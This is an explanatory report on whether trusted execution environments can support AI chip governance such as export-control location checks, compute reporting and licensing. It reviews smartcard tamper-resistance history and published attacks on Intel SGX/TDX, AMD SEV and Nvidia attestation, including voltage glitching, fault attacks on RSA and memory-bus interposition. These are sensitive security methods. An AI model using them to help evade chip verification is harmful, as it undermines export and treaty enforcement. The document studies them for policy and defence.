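# Broken trusted execution environments and what they mean for AI chip governance

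## What AI chip governance asks of a chip

AI chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia. The United States restricts their export, above all to China, but smugglers still move them across borders, so some researchers and lawmakers want to build part of the enforcement into the hardware. An on-chip mechanism, or hardware-enabled mechanism, is a feature of an AI chip or its housing that reports on, verifies or limits what people do with the chip. The most immediate use is export control. A treaty limiting the most powerful AI systems would also need a way for each side to check the other's data centres, and chips that report on their own use are one option.

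All of these proposals need a mechanism that works while the chip sits in a building owned by the party it constrains. Engineers have tried for thirty years to make hardware that protects its secrets in that position, from smartcards to server processors, and researchers have broken one design after another. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, wrote in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that attackers had regularly bypassed the protections of current server products in the ten years since they appeared. This record raises the question of whether an on-chip mechanism can withstand attacks by a government that owns the chip.

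### Location, reporting and licensing

Under proposals for AI chip governance, a chip would have to do up to three things: prove roughly where it is, report accurately what it has computed, and stop working without a current licence.

Location verification is the simplest of these requirements and the closest to adoption. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, favours a method based on timing. Satellite positioning is unsuitable because the signals reach data centres poorly and researchers have faked them for about $200. In the timing method, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes five milliseconds to arrive, the chip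 is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

An owner can slow the reply down, but that only makes the chip look farther away, and a regulator can treat any slow reply as inconclusive. The owner can also speed it up, within limits, by using a private fibre line. This avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet, so it beats any threshold that allows for them. A regulator could instead base the threshold on the speed of light in a vacuum, which no owner can beat. IAPS tried this against real network timings and found that chips that were where their owners said would often fail the test, perhaps more than half the time.

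The reply time only limits how far away the replying device can be, though, and that device may not be the chip. Suppose the chip is in China but is documented as being in Malaysia. A relay computer in Malaysia would reply too late if it had to forward the challenge to China and wait for the answer, but it could reply at once if it held a copy of the chip's secret key. IAPS therefore assumes that the chip can keep its key from its owner, and largely leaves it to other work to defend that assumption. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that timing checks are affordable and would give investigators leads, but warns that policymakers have given too little attention to their shortcomings.

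A more ambitious goal is a truthful report of the computation a chip has done. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes chips that would let their users prove to an outsider how much computation went into training a model, or which dataset was used, without handing over the data.

CNAS describes a security module on the chip that could enforce licensing. The module would check for up-to-date software and, where the rules require one, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either were missing, it would block the chip from operating. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of three chip-security bills that are candidates for the Senate's annual defence bill. The Act deals with location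 but does not go as far as the CNAS design. Its text says it does not require a kill switch, as its supporters point out in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

Location checks and reports of computation can't be trusted once someone else can sign with the chip's key. But a licence can fail even if every key stays secret, because the owner may find a way to bypass the check.

### Inside a trusted execution environment

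CNAS would base the reporting on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor meant to prevent even whoever runs the machine from reading or altering its code and data. Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that timing checks can use the same equipment. Under the industry's definition, in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a TEE guarantees that outsiders cannot read or change data in use, or change the code that processes it.

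A TEE's protection begins with memory. A server processor keeps most of its working data on separate memory chips, where anyone who controls the operating system can normally read it. A TEE encrypts this data as it leaves the processor and decrypts it as it returns, using a key that software cannot access. Intel SGX does this for a single program, called an enclave. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX do it for a whole virtual computer, called a confidential virtual machine. Nvidia's AI chips have their memory in the same package as the processor. The data in that memory is unencrypted, but a barrier blocks access from outside.

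Secrecy is not much use to a distant party who cannot tell what software is running behind the barrier. So at start-up the hardware measures the software by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that differs if anyone has altered the code, and stores it as a record of what was loaded.

The manufacturer also fuses a different secret into each chip. The chip's attestation key is based on this secret, and the chip uses the key to sign a report of its measurements, called an attestation. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Anyone who knows the manufacturer's public key can then trace the signatures from the report back to the manufacturer.

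### One attestation, from factory to verifier

Nvidia publishes few details of how this works on its products. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of it for the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and hardware and comparing the results with the company's patents.

The chain starts in the factory, where Nvidia burns a Device Identity Key into the chip's fuses and certifies it. A verifier has to trust that nobody at Nvidia or its suppliers kept a copy of the key. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists six assumptions behind any TEE of this sort. Several apply at this step: the design is as secure as the company claims, the factory built that design, and nobody who later has physical access to the chip can cheaply extract the key.

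Each time the H100 starts, permanent code inside it begins a sequence that loads the firmware, the chip's low-level control software, and checks its signatures. The chip then mixes its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to produce the attestation key, so different firmware gives a different key. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Outsiders mostly cannot inspect the circuits and code that carry out these steps. Gu and colleagues tried reading every control register that the host computer can address. With the protection on, almost all of the roughly four million reads returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values, and Nvidia has published no specification that would explain why they need to.

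The verifier is a program inside a confidential virtual machine on the server's main processor, because Nvidia's protection works only in combination with AMD's or Intel's. Anyone who breaks into that virtual machine therefore undermines the GPU's protection too. The verifier collects five certificates, leading from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It replaces the root with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplied the original. It then checks the signatures and queries an Nvidia server to see whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. After these checks, it fetches the report, which holds 64 measurement records, and compares them with reference values from another Nvidia server. A sound protocol also puts a fresh challenge into each request, so that the owner cannot replay an old report.

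Much of the trust therefore rests with Nvidia, which certifies the chip, keeps the list of revoked certificates and decides what the correct measurements are. As Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, this means that anyone who has the chip's key, or who can certify a new one, can sign valid-looking reports about any software without having a chip.

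Even a genuine attestation report covers less than a regulator would want. It describes the software at start-up, and ANSSI points out that the host can later add memory pages that the report doesn't include. The report also doesn't identify who operates the machine, a gap that *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) takes as its starting point. Gloria Z notes that an attestation for one virtual machine gives no information about a second one on the same hardware, which may be the bigger problem for a treaty. By her rough calculation, an owner who diverted 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit in one draft treaty, in about 100 days without breaking any TEE.

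### Getting at the secret

An owner who wants to break a trusted execution environment has several ways to do it. One is to use a side channel, an unintended signal, such as timing or power use, that reveals a secret. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives a simplified example in which a cryptographic routine processes a secret number one binary digit at a time, performing one operation for each 0 and two for each 1. A record of the chip's power use therefore reveals the number. The programmer can fix this leak by adding a dummy operation for each 0. Other leaks come from the processor's design, and ANSSI warns that software fixes are not enough for some of them.

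Fault injection means forcing a chip into an error, for example by disturbing its voltage, so that it leaks a secret or skips a check. It is an obvious threat to operating licences because the owner only needs the chip to keep running as if the licence were valid, and doesn't have to learn any secret.

Designers have three kinds of protection against people who open the device. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to open, tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that somebody opened it, and tamper-responsive hardware destroys its secrets when somebody opens it. CNAS thinks tamper evidence could be sufficient where inspectors can visit from time to time, so its value depends as much on the diplomacy needed to arrange those visits as on engineering.

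The number of chips that one successful attack compromises also matters. If each chip has its own key, an owner who extracts one key can lie about only that chip and must start again with the next. A class break is a single successful attack that then works against every device of the same kind. A smuggler with ten thousand chips to hide would want either a class break or an extraction method practical enough to repeat ten thousand times.

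### Whose building it is

A threat model is the list of attackers and attacks that a design is meant to withstand. Companies developed today's server TEEs largely to sell cloud computing, and the threat model reflects that. A hospital renting a server wants to know that the cloud company's administrators and other customers on the same machine cannot read its records. ANSSI distinguishes four kinds of attacker: another customer, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain, including anyone powerful enough to coerce suppliers. Server TEEs are meant to protect against the first two. According to ANSSI, vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks, as well as supply-chain attacks by states or anyone else.

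Other threat models set slightly different limits. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes some basic physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the connections between chips, but excludes long or invasive ones, such as scraping a chip open and probing it under an electron microscope. Gu and colleagues describe Nvidia's model as similar. It assumes that an attacker can tap and alter traffic between the processor and GPU but cannot cut into the package. None of these models covers an attacker with a laboratory and plenty of time. The Consortium aims to make attacks uneconomic, and it observes that nation states may judge the economics differently.

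This is a reasonable trade-off for the cloud. The operator has locked doors, cameras and a reputation to lose, and the customer relies on those for physical security. ANSSI advises customers who suspect their operator to find one they trust or run their own hardware. A regulator cannot follow that advice, because the operator is the party under suspicion. The operator also has the chip for years, can buy spares and destroy them while practicing attacks, and employs the guards.

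Cloud TEEs don't guarantee availability, so an operator can unplug a machine at any time, and the customer suffers an outage. In chip governance, an unplugged chip stops reporting, which IAPS would treat as grounds for suspicion. An expiring licence goes further, because the owner loses the use of a chip that stops reporting.

A cloud customer simply trusts the chip's manufacturer. Under American export controls, the verifying government and the chip designer are on the same side, and a foreign state would have to gain access to the design or the keys from outside. Under a treaty, however, the United States would be one of the parties under inspection, and Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all within its jurisdiction. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for such an agreement to depend only on vendors from one country.

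Avellar argues that a mechanism can be worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion remains possible. CNAS and IAPS both grade adversaries by how much they will spend and whether they mind getting caught. Modest security may deter a company that fears losing its export licence. An openly adversarial owner, such as an intelligence agency, spends heavily and does not care who finds out. Tamper evidence does little to deter such an owner, and IAPS requires "provably secure" hardware or software in that case. Commercial TEEs fall far short of this. When ANSSI published its paper in October 2025, Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, did not yet have a profile for evaluating TEEs for secure remote use.

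## Ross Anderson and the first decades of tamper resistance, 1990s to 2020

In 1991, IBM divided the people who might attack its security hardware into three classes according to their resources. Class I attackers are clever outsiders with modest equipment, who mostly exploit existing weaknesses. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders with specialist training and often sophisticated tools. Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists and use the most advanced equipment. A state-level attacker belongs in Class III.

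Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, spent decades testing how well commercial hardware resisted attackers. In *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), he recalls that when he was working as a banker in 1986, a salesman told him smartcards were secure because the machinery to make them cost $20 million. Anderson didn't believe it but couldn't prove the man wrong.

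Anderson and Kuhn (1996) argued in *Tamper Resistance: A Cautionary Note* that the critical question is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. The security modules that banks used to protect customers' PINs were little more than computers in safes, with switches that cut the power to the memory when someone opened the lid. A service engineer could disable the switches on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks tolerated this because they kept the modules in supervised computer rooms, but pay-TV subscribers have their equipment at home, where nobody supervises them.

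One of their examples was a Dallas Semiconductor chip from a series that a European signals security agency had called the most secure processors on general sale. The chip kept its programs and data encrypted in outside memory, but it encrypted them one byte at a time, so each byte had only 256 possible values. Kuhn fed the chip altered bytes, used its visible reactions to work out what they decrypted to, and eventually learned enough to make it output everything it held. He did not have to open the chip or find a flaw in the cipher. The work took less than three months in a student laboratory, with a personal computer and about $300 of other equipment, which made it a Class I attack.

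Anderson and Kuhn knew of only two packages designed to withstand a Class III opponent with unsupervised access, and both came from nuclear arms control. One was a missile sensor for a treaty that never took effect. The other was a seismic sensor that was used to check compliance with a nuclear test ban. Engineers put it in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete, so that the seismometers would probably register any tampering. Inspectors also made random visits. These measures only had to reveal tampering, which is easier than keeping a secret. To protect the codes that arm nuclear weapons, designers used explosives as well as armed guards. After tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre across survived the blast, programmers began storing each key in two parts, more than a millimetre apart. A senior official at a military agency who read a draft of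 the paper agreed that chips could not keep their contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that designers could at most impose cost and delay.

### The pay-TV contest

Few people seriously attacked smartcards until satellite broadcasters adopted them. Someone who broke the card in their own mobile phone could only charge calls to their own account. Satellite signals covered most of Europe, but broadcasters had usually bought the rights to a film for only one or two countries and could not sell cards elsewhere. When *Star Trek* broadcasts were encrypted in 1993, German viewers had no legal way to watch them, and many computer science students started looking for weaknesses. Ireland and Canada had no law against selling forged cards, so pirates there could sell them openly.

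Pay-TV cards were a good target because they often all contained the same secret key. Extracting it from one card was a class break, because the attacker could then make as many working copies as they could sell. A thief who extracted the key from a bank card got access to only one customer's account. This difference came from how each industry distributed its keys, and banks sometimes distributed theirs poorly. Anderson and Kuhn (1997), in *Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices*, reported that one planned electronic purse would have only 10,000 different signing keys per bank, few enough for criminals to collect a large share.

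The earliest attacks on pay-TV smartcards worked without opening the chip. Some broadcasters issued cards that could decode every channel, then sent a signal cancelling the channels a subscriber hadn't paid for. Subscribers stopped the card from receiving or recording the signal, in some cases with a piece of sticky tape. After manufacturers blocked these attacks, pirates opened the chips and placed fine needles on the wires that carried data between processor and memory. Broadcasters responded by storing spare keys in each card and switching to a new one whenever forgeries appeared, which cut off the pirates' customers until the pirates repeated the attack. Then Oliver Kömmerling, a German specialist in breaking chips, found that damaging a small part of the processor made it step through its entire memory in order, including the spare keys. Kömmerling and Kuhn wrote in *Design Principles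 for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* that attackers had already used many such methods against widely deployed systems, and that the cards of the time offered little protection.

In 1995 the chipmaker STM covered its chip with a sensor mesh, a fine line zigzagging across the top layer of metal. The chip overwrote its keys if it detected a break or short circuit in the line when it started up. To get past a mesh, attackers used a focused ion beam workstation, which can cut through metal and lay down new connections a few tens of nanometres wide. They could drill through the mesh and repair it while the card was switched off and could not detect the break. These machines cost several million dollars in 1996, but laboratories of all kinds own them, and Anderson's chapter gives a rental price of about $100 an hour. A Class I attacker could therefore use Class III equipment, and Anderson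 came to regard IBM's scheme for classifying attackers as dated.

Broadcasters also moved the decryption into special circuits that were harder for pirates to copy. In the first version, a separate chip worked out the key for the current programme whether or not the subscriber was entitled to it, then passed the key to the card's processor, which checked entitlement. Pirates tapped the wire between the two to get the key. By the late 1990s, some pirates were hiring commercial laboratories to reconstruct whole chips.

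In 1998 the cryptographer Paul Kocher announced differential power analysis, which needs no needles. The attacker records a smartcard's power use over several hundred cryptographic computations and guesses one bit of the key. The attacker then uses the guess to sort the recordings into two groups, one of which should show slightly higher power use if the guess is right. A difference between the groups' averages suggests that it is. Every smartcard on the market turned out to be highly vulnerable, and the industry lost a couple of years developing countermeasures.

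One countermeasure is to randomise the computation. To decrypt a message *c*, a card using the RSA cipher raises it to a secret power *d*. It can instead split *d* into two random parts that add up to *d*, raise *c* to each, and multiply the results. This gives the same answer, but the intermediate numbers differ each time. Anderson, Bond and colleagues warn in *Cryptographic processors* (2005) that a real card would need more than this. Some designers had also inserted dummy instructions at random moments, but attackers could use software to realign the recordings.

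Fault injection was just as cheap. RSA signatures depend on two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, whose product *n* is public. To save time, a card computes each signature in two halves, one for each prime. If a brief disturbance corrupts only the half for *q*, the card produces a faulty signature *S*. For a message *M* and public exponent *e*, *S*^*e* − *M* is then divisible by *p* but not by *q*, so its greatest common divisor with *n* is *p*. Anderson and Kuhn pointed out in 1997 that one such signature reveals the whole key. A card can prevent this by checking each signature before releasing it. In 2002 Anderson and his Cambridge colleague Sergei Skorobogatov showed that light could also cause precise faults. They changed single bits in a chip's memory with a photographer's flashgun they had bought second-hand for $30.

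All this improved the cards. By 2005 Anderson and colleagues judged that attacking a recent design was expensive and slow, although no single low-cost defence could protect a card. The defences had to work together but often failed to, because separate teams built the hardware, the operating system and the application, and shared as little information as possible for security.

### The IBM 4758

Anderson's group also supplied the best evidence that tamper resistance can work. The IBM 4758 was the leading commercial cryptographic processor of the early 2000s, a card that banks plugged into servers to protect their keys and their customers' PINs. It was the first commercial product to reach level 4, the top level of tamper resistance in the US government's certification scheme, and IBM designed it to stop Class III attackers.

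The IBM 4758's electronics sit inside solid aluminium shielding, and a filter on the power supply removes the signals used in power analysis. A urethane membrane with four overlapping zigzag conducting patterns surrounds the shielding. IBM embedded the membrane in a chemically similar material, so anyone cutting inwards would struggle to detect a conducting line, let alone attach a wire to bypass it. The device monitors the membrane constantly, whereas a smartcard's mesh does nothing when the power is off. If a line breaks, the 4758 erases its keys and never works again. The batteries are outside the membrane, so a service engineer has no reason to open it.

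Anderson and his students tried hard to break the 4758 between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way into the hardware. In *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets*, Anderson (2001) told other researchers that the field had "more or less got to the point that the hardware can be trusted". The same group was breaking smartcards with second-hand equipment at the time, so the 4758 really was harder to break than a smartcard, though an intelligence agency might have succeeded where a university group failed.

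Most banks ran IBM software on the 4758 that accepted more than a hundred commands, many of them there for compatibility with older machines. Anderson worried that some sequence of permitted commands would reveal a secret, because he had seen something similar in a module he had designed. A bank was changing its account numbers and wanted its customers to keep their PINs, so it asked for a command that would take an old and a new account number and return the correction needed to make the same PIN work with both. Anderson's side supplied the command and warned the bank to remove it after use, but the bank left it in place. More than a year later, a programmer realised he could enter the managing director's account number along with his own and calculate the director's PIN from the answer.

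Anderson and his student Mike Bond then found exploitable flaws in IBM's application. A programmer with access to the host computer could send the 4758 a series of legitimate commands that made it leak PINs or keys. The level 4 certificate remained accurate, since it covered only the hardware. The 2020 chapter also describes the reverse case, a smartcard whose operating system had a very high rating but ran on a chip with no real defence against probing.

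The Clipper chip, an early attempt by the US government to enforce a policy through hardware, also failed through a flaw in its protocol. The Clinton administration proposed the chip in 1993 for encrypting communications. Each message carried a field from which the FBI could recover the key, and the chip was supposed to protect its secrets against a well-funded adversary. But the checksum that tied the field to the message was only 16 bits long. Matt Blaze found that a user could defeat the policy without opening the chip by trying keys until a useless field passed the check, which would take about 65,000 attempts. Anderson and Kuhn also heard from a source they considered reliable that at least one American chipmaker had reverse-engineered the Clipper chip shortly after its launch.

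### The price of an alarm

A device that destroys its secrets when disturbed will sometimes do so by mistake. Cold is the worst problem. Computer memory holds its contents longer when chilled, so an attacker could freeze a device, cut the power and break in before the keys fade. The better security modules therefore treat low temperatures as an attack. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, so a module with this alarm can destroy itself during delivery. Anderson's group bought some on eBay that did not work when they arrived. Vibration, power surges and electromagnetic interference can also cause false alarms.

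Designers tend to switch off tamper sensors that raise too many false alarms. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of smartcards with a circuit that detected an unusually slow clock, a sign that somebody was stepping through the program. Ordinary card readers produced such erratic clock signals at start-up that the operating system stopped using the circuit, which left attackers free to step through the program. Larger packages are more prone to false alarms, and sealing a device limits the heat it can get rid of. Both problems would make AI chips harder to enclose, and each false alarm could disable a lawful owner's expensive hardware.

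### Three verdicts on single chips

Anderson's opinion of single chips, which have no room for a membrane like the 4758's, changed over the three editions of his textbook. In 2001 he knew of no technology, or combination of technologies, that could make a smartcard resist a skilled and determined attacker. In 2008 he thought this was "still almost true", but an attacker might now be delayed by a year and have to spend over a million dollars, without being certain of success. By 2020 he thought the attackers were catching up. Most security chips still had features about 100 nanometres across, while makers of test equipment were preparing for 9 nanometres. Researchers had learned to read a chip's stored data directly with an electron microscope, getting perhaps half a dozen bits wrong in a typical card. Chinese laboratories would reconstruct a circuit for 30 cents a gate, or about $30,000 for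 a typical smartcard. Anderson expected the cost of cloning a card to fall through the tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps into the thousands.

These prices don't carry over directly to AI chips, which are far more complex and have much smaller features. Large chips can be harder to attack, because a security circuit can be hidden among billions of other transistors. Sony put such a circuit in the PlayStation 2 in 2000 to control which accessories would work, and rival manufacturers needed several years and millions of dollars to catch up.

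Small features don't protect a chip from methods nobody has invented yet. In 2001 Anderson advised the chipmaker Actel on the design that became the ProASIC3, a programmable chip with its own encryption circuit. The designers built in countermeasures to all the attacks they knew about. Transistors give off a few photons when they switch, and in 2008 two researchers used an expensive light detector to read keys from an outdated chip by picking up these photons. They doubted the method would work on newer chips with smaller features. The following year Skorobogatov used it on the ProASIC3 with a detector sold to amateur astronomers, after finding a way to make the chip glow more brightly. Anderson called the episode embarrassing, and a reminder of how quickly attacks improve once experts start to refine them.

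A pay-TV company can cheaply send its customers new cards if the old ones are compromised. An AI chip's owner keeps the same circuits for years, and although the manufacturer can update the firmware, it cannot add a shield against a new kind of measurement. A mechanism that is secure when the chip is sold must therefore also withstand attacks discovered during the chip's working life.

### Stopping attacks from scaling

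By 2020 Anderson expected engineers to build systems from chips whose keys attackers could extract with some effort, and in his chapter he focused on how to stop attacks from scaling. In 1996 he and Kuhn had similarly advised designers to avoid secrets that every device shares, make sure that the loss of a moderate number of devices isn't a disaster, and have hostile experts test the system before criminals do. Anderson also thought that if devices went online even occasionally, the demands on the hardware were much less severe than in satellite television, where the cards only received signals.

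Giving each chip its own key doesn't help if someone else has a copy. According to documents from the whistleblower Edward Snowden, the British intelligence agency GCHQ obtained the keys to millions of SIM cards by hacking the systems that the manufacturer Gemalto used to load the keys onto the cards, so it didn't need to break the cards themselves.

Anderson also warned designers to expect trouble when the customer is the adversary. Customers may have a legal right to break some protection mechanisms, such as those in printer cartridges, and may even feel morally obliged to do so.

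Pay-TV piracy eventually fell partly because chips became more secure, but much of the improvement came from prosecuting and suing pirates, and from coordinating technical and legal measures. This required laws in the places where the pirates operated, and Canada did not have one until 2002. An exporter could use the same combination against a smuggler or a company with assets to lose. A government that breaks the chips in its own data centres need not fear prosecution at home, so any penalty would have to come from other states.

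## Attacks on Intel SGX, AMD SEV and their successors, 2018 to 2026

Researchers first attacked Intel SGX and AMD SEV with software. The damage depended largely on which secret an attack exposed. If an attacker obtains an attestation key, the manufacturer can often revoke it and have the chip derive a new one from a deeper secret. This doesn't help if the attacker has the deeper secret, or has exploited a circuit that will leak the new key in the same way.

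### Foreshadow

Memory encryption protects an enclave's data only outside the processor. Inside the processor, recently used data sits unencrypted in a small store called the cache, and SGX relied on access checks to stop other programs from reading it. A program outside the enclave that tried to read the enclave's memory got a dummy value.

However, modern processors use speculative execution, which means they start work on instructions before they know whether they should run them, and discard the results if they shouldn't. The discarded work still leaves traces in the cache, which another program can detect by timing how long data takes to arrive. An earlier attack, Meltdown, used these traces to read an operating system's memory, but it failed against SGX because the speculative instructions also received the dummy value.

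*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) showed a way around this. The operating system manages the tables that record where each page of memory is, even for enclaves. If an attacker marked an enclave's page as absent, the processor stopped translating the address before it reached the SGX check, but still passed the real data from the cache to the speculative instructions.

The Foreshadow attack required neither physical access nor a mistake in the enclave's code, and its basic version did not need administrator rights. With those rights, an attacker could read an enclave's entire memory without the enclave running. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (2019) describes how the team extracted the key from the enclave Intel had written to sign attestation reports, then forged reports that Intel's attestation service accepted. To protect privacy,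 Intel had designed the reports so that nobody could tell which machine had signed them, so an attacker could use one leaked key to pass off any number of fake machines as genuine until Intel revoked it.

The researchers reported Foreshadow to Intel in January 2018. The fix combined operating system updates with new microcode, the low-level processor instructions that a manufacturer can replace. Foreshadow had not exposed each processor's master secret, which only the key-derivation circuits can use, so updated chips could derive new attestation keys and verifiers could stop accepting the old ones.

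### Voltage faults against SGX

SGX also checked that nobody had altered an enclave's data while it was in memory. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues got past this check by causing errors inside the processor, before the results reached memory. Many Intel processors let administrators adjust the supply voltage from software to save power and reduce heat. The researchers briefly lowered the voltage while an enclave was running. This caused errors in multiplications and some encryption instructions, but not in additions, and the researchers used the wrong results to recover RSA and AES keys. Anderson and Kuhn had described this kind of RSA attack for smartcards in 1997. Faulty multiplications could also make a correct program read or write the wrong part of memory, so protecting only the cryptographic code would not have been enough.

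Intel learned of the attack in June 2019 and released updates that December to lock the voltage at its default setting (The Hacker News, 2019). The updates also made attestation show whether the voltage control was off, so a remote verifier could reject a machine that had left it on. Murdock and colleagues warned that someone with physical access might still send false commands to the voltage regulator, a separate chip on the motherboard.

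*VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) used about $30 of hardware to send commands to the processor's voltage regulator, which could not check that they came from the processor. The attack recovered keys from SGX enclaves on fully updated machines. It also caused errors that changing the voltage through software had not, such as delayed writes to memory. Intel replied that "opening the case and tampering of internal hardware" was outside SGX's threat model and that it would not address the problem further.

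This reply surprised people who had thought SGX protected against an untrusted cloud operator. Murdock and colleagues had listed physical access in SGX's threat model, and Chen and colleagues quote Microsoft's cloud service and the software company Fortanix promising protection from insiders or from the infrastructure provider. The disagreement is partly about which physical attacks count. The original SGX protected data on the memory bus, which connects the processor to memory, but that does not stop an attacker who controls the power supply.

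### AMD's memory tables and versioned keys

AMD's first version of SEV encrypted a virtual machine's memory but did not protect its integrity. The host software still controlled the table that mapped the virtual machine's pages to physical memory. *SEVered* (Morbitzer, Huber and colleagues, 2018) used this control to make a virtual machine disclose its own contents. When a visitor requested a public file from a web server inside the virtual machine, the host could change the table so that the server sent a different page instead, decrypted.

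The attack needed no physical access and no flaw in the web server. In the researchers' test, it extracted all two gigabytes of the virtual machine's memory at about 79 kilobytes a second, which works out at a little over seven hours. They concluded that AMD would have to change the hardware. AMD did so with SEV-SNP, which tracks the owner of each memory page and blocks this kind of remapping. The feature arrived only with AMD's third generation of EPYC server processors, known as Milan.

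SEV-SNP also changed how AMD protects attestation keys. Earlier chips had one permanent key each, so anyone who extracted it through a flaw in old firmware could forge reports about any later firmware. In SEV-SNP, the key depends on the firmware's version number. The chip starts with a root secret in its fuses and applies a one-way hash function 255 − *v* times, where *v* is the version, then repeats the process for other parts of the firmware. Anyone who has the result for version 3 can apply the hash again to get version 2, but cannot reverse it to get version 4. If the secret for version 3 leaks, AMD can release version 4 and customers can require it.

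This works only while the root secret stays hidden. AMD's security processor, a small separate core inside the main chip, manages the keys. At each start-up, it first runs permanent code that checks whether AMD has approved the firmware. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) showed that a brief drop in voltage could make this code accept an attacker's firmware. If the attacker labelled that firmware version 255, the highest possible, the chip passed on the root secret without hashing it. The attacker could then compute valid keys for every firmware version, including ones AMD had not yet written.

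The equipment cost about $40, and preparing one of the target machines took under four hours. The attack worked on all three generations of AMD processors that then supported SEV. It required physical access to an AMD chip, but not the victim's, so an attacker could extract a key at home and use it to forge reports for a machine elsewhere.

Buhren and Krachenfels suggested deriving the key from a hash of the firmware instead of its declared version number. An attacker's firmware would then receive only keys tied to that firmware, which no verifier would accept. Nvidia's H100 already does something similar. The researchers also thought voltage sensors were promising. Many smartcards have them, and Nvidia has patented a version for larger chips, though any particular sensor might miss some voltage disturbances. Moving the voltage regulator inside the chip would not be enough, because attackers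 can also cause faults with electromagnetic pulses.

In May 2026 researchers recovered AMD's root secret again, this time without physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used a flaw in Milan's permanent start-up code to run their own code on the security processor. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 without technical details. It had prevented such code from reading the fuses that hold the root secret, but had not properly prevented it from writing to fuses, and Shen and Qin used this write access to recover the secret. They could then forge reports for any firmware version.

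An attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware. A data centre's owner has both. The owner would have to repeat the attack on each chip, but would not have to open any servers. On Milan, this largely removes the practical difficulty of needing physical access, as the 2021 attack did.

### Reading the memory bus

The original SGX, on personal computers, encrypted the same data differently with each write to memory. It could protect only about 512 megabytes, far too little for a server. To protect up to a terabyte, Intel adopted a simpler, deterministic scheme for its server chips, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel also dropped the cryptographic checks for altered or outdated memory. AMD's encryption is deterministic too.

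Someone watching the memory bus can't read the data directly but can see when a value repeats. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) used this to steal an Intel signing key, in an attack first disclosed in October 2025. When Intel's certification enclave signs something, it looks up entries in a small table of numbers, and the secret key determines which entries. The researchers placed a device between a memory module and its slot, recorded the ciphertext of each table entry, and recovered the key from a single signature by recognising the entries as the enclave used them.

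This key certifies the attestation keys on an Intel machine. The researchers could use it to certify their own keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. The machine had every available update, and Intel's system rated it as fully trusted. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from ordinary cryptographic software inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to these processors that prevents host software from seeing ciphertext, but it doesn't hide the ciphertext from a device on the bus.

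The attack also requires control of the machine's operating system, which an owner already has. The equipment cost under $1,000, much of it second-hand, and the researchers say a hobbyist could assemble it. Earlier work had put the cost of watching a memory bus at about $170,000, and companies selling TEE-based services had cited the need for expensive laboratory equipment as a reason not to worry. Two other attacks in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, had already used devices on the memory bus to break SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap read the traffic, and Battering RAM made several addresses refer to the same place in memory.

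The damage could extend well beyond the attacked machine. The blockchain network Secret, whose currency had a market value of $57 million, kept the same master key in the enclave of every computer that validated its transactions. Chuang and colleagues recovered the key by attacking a single computer, without using the stolen Intel key. Anderson had warned in the 1990s against this kind of shared secret.

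Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), published on the day of the disclosure, treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason. Intel also told the researchers that microcode cannot change the memory encryption circuits in current processors. Intel could revoke the stolen key, but the owner could extract its replacement the same way. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel discontinued the older, more resistant form of SGX partly because of its performance, and describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic.

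Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only particular processors known to be in safe places. Several blockchain projects now do this. The approach makes sense for customers who trust a cloud company's guards, but an on-chip location check can't replace those guards because it also relies on the chip's key.

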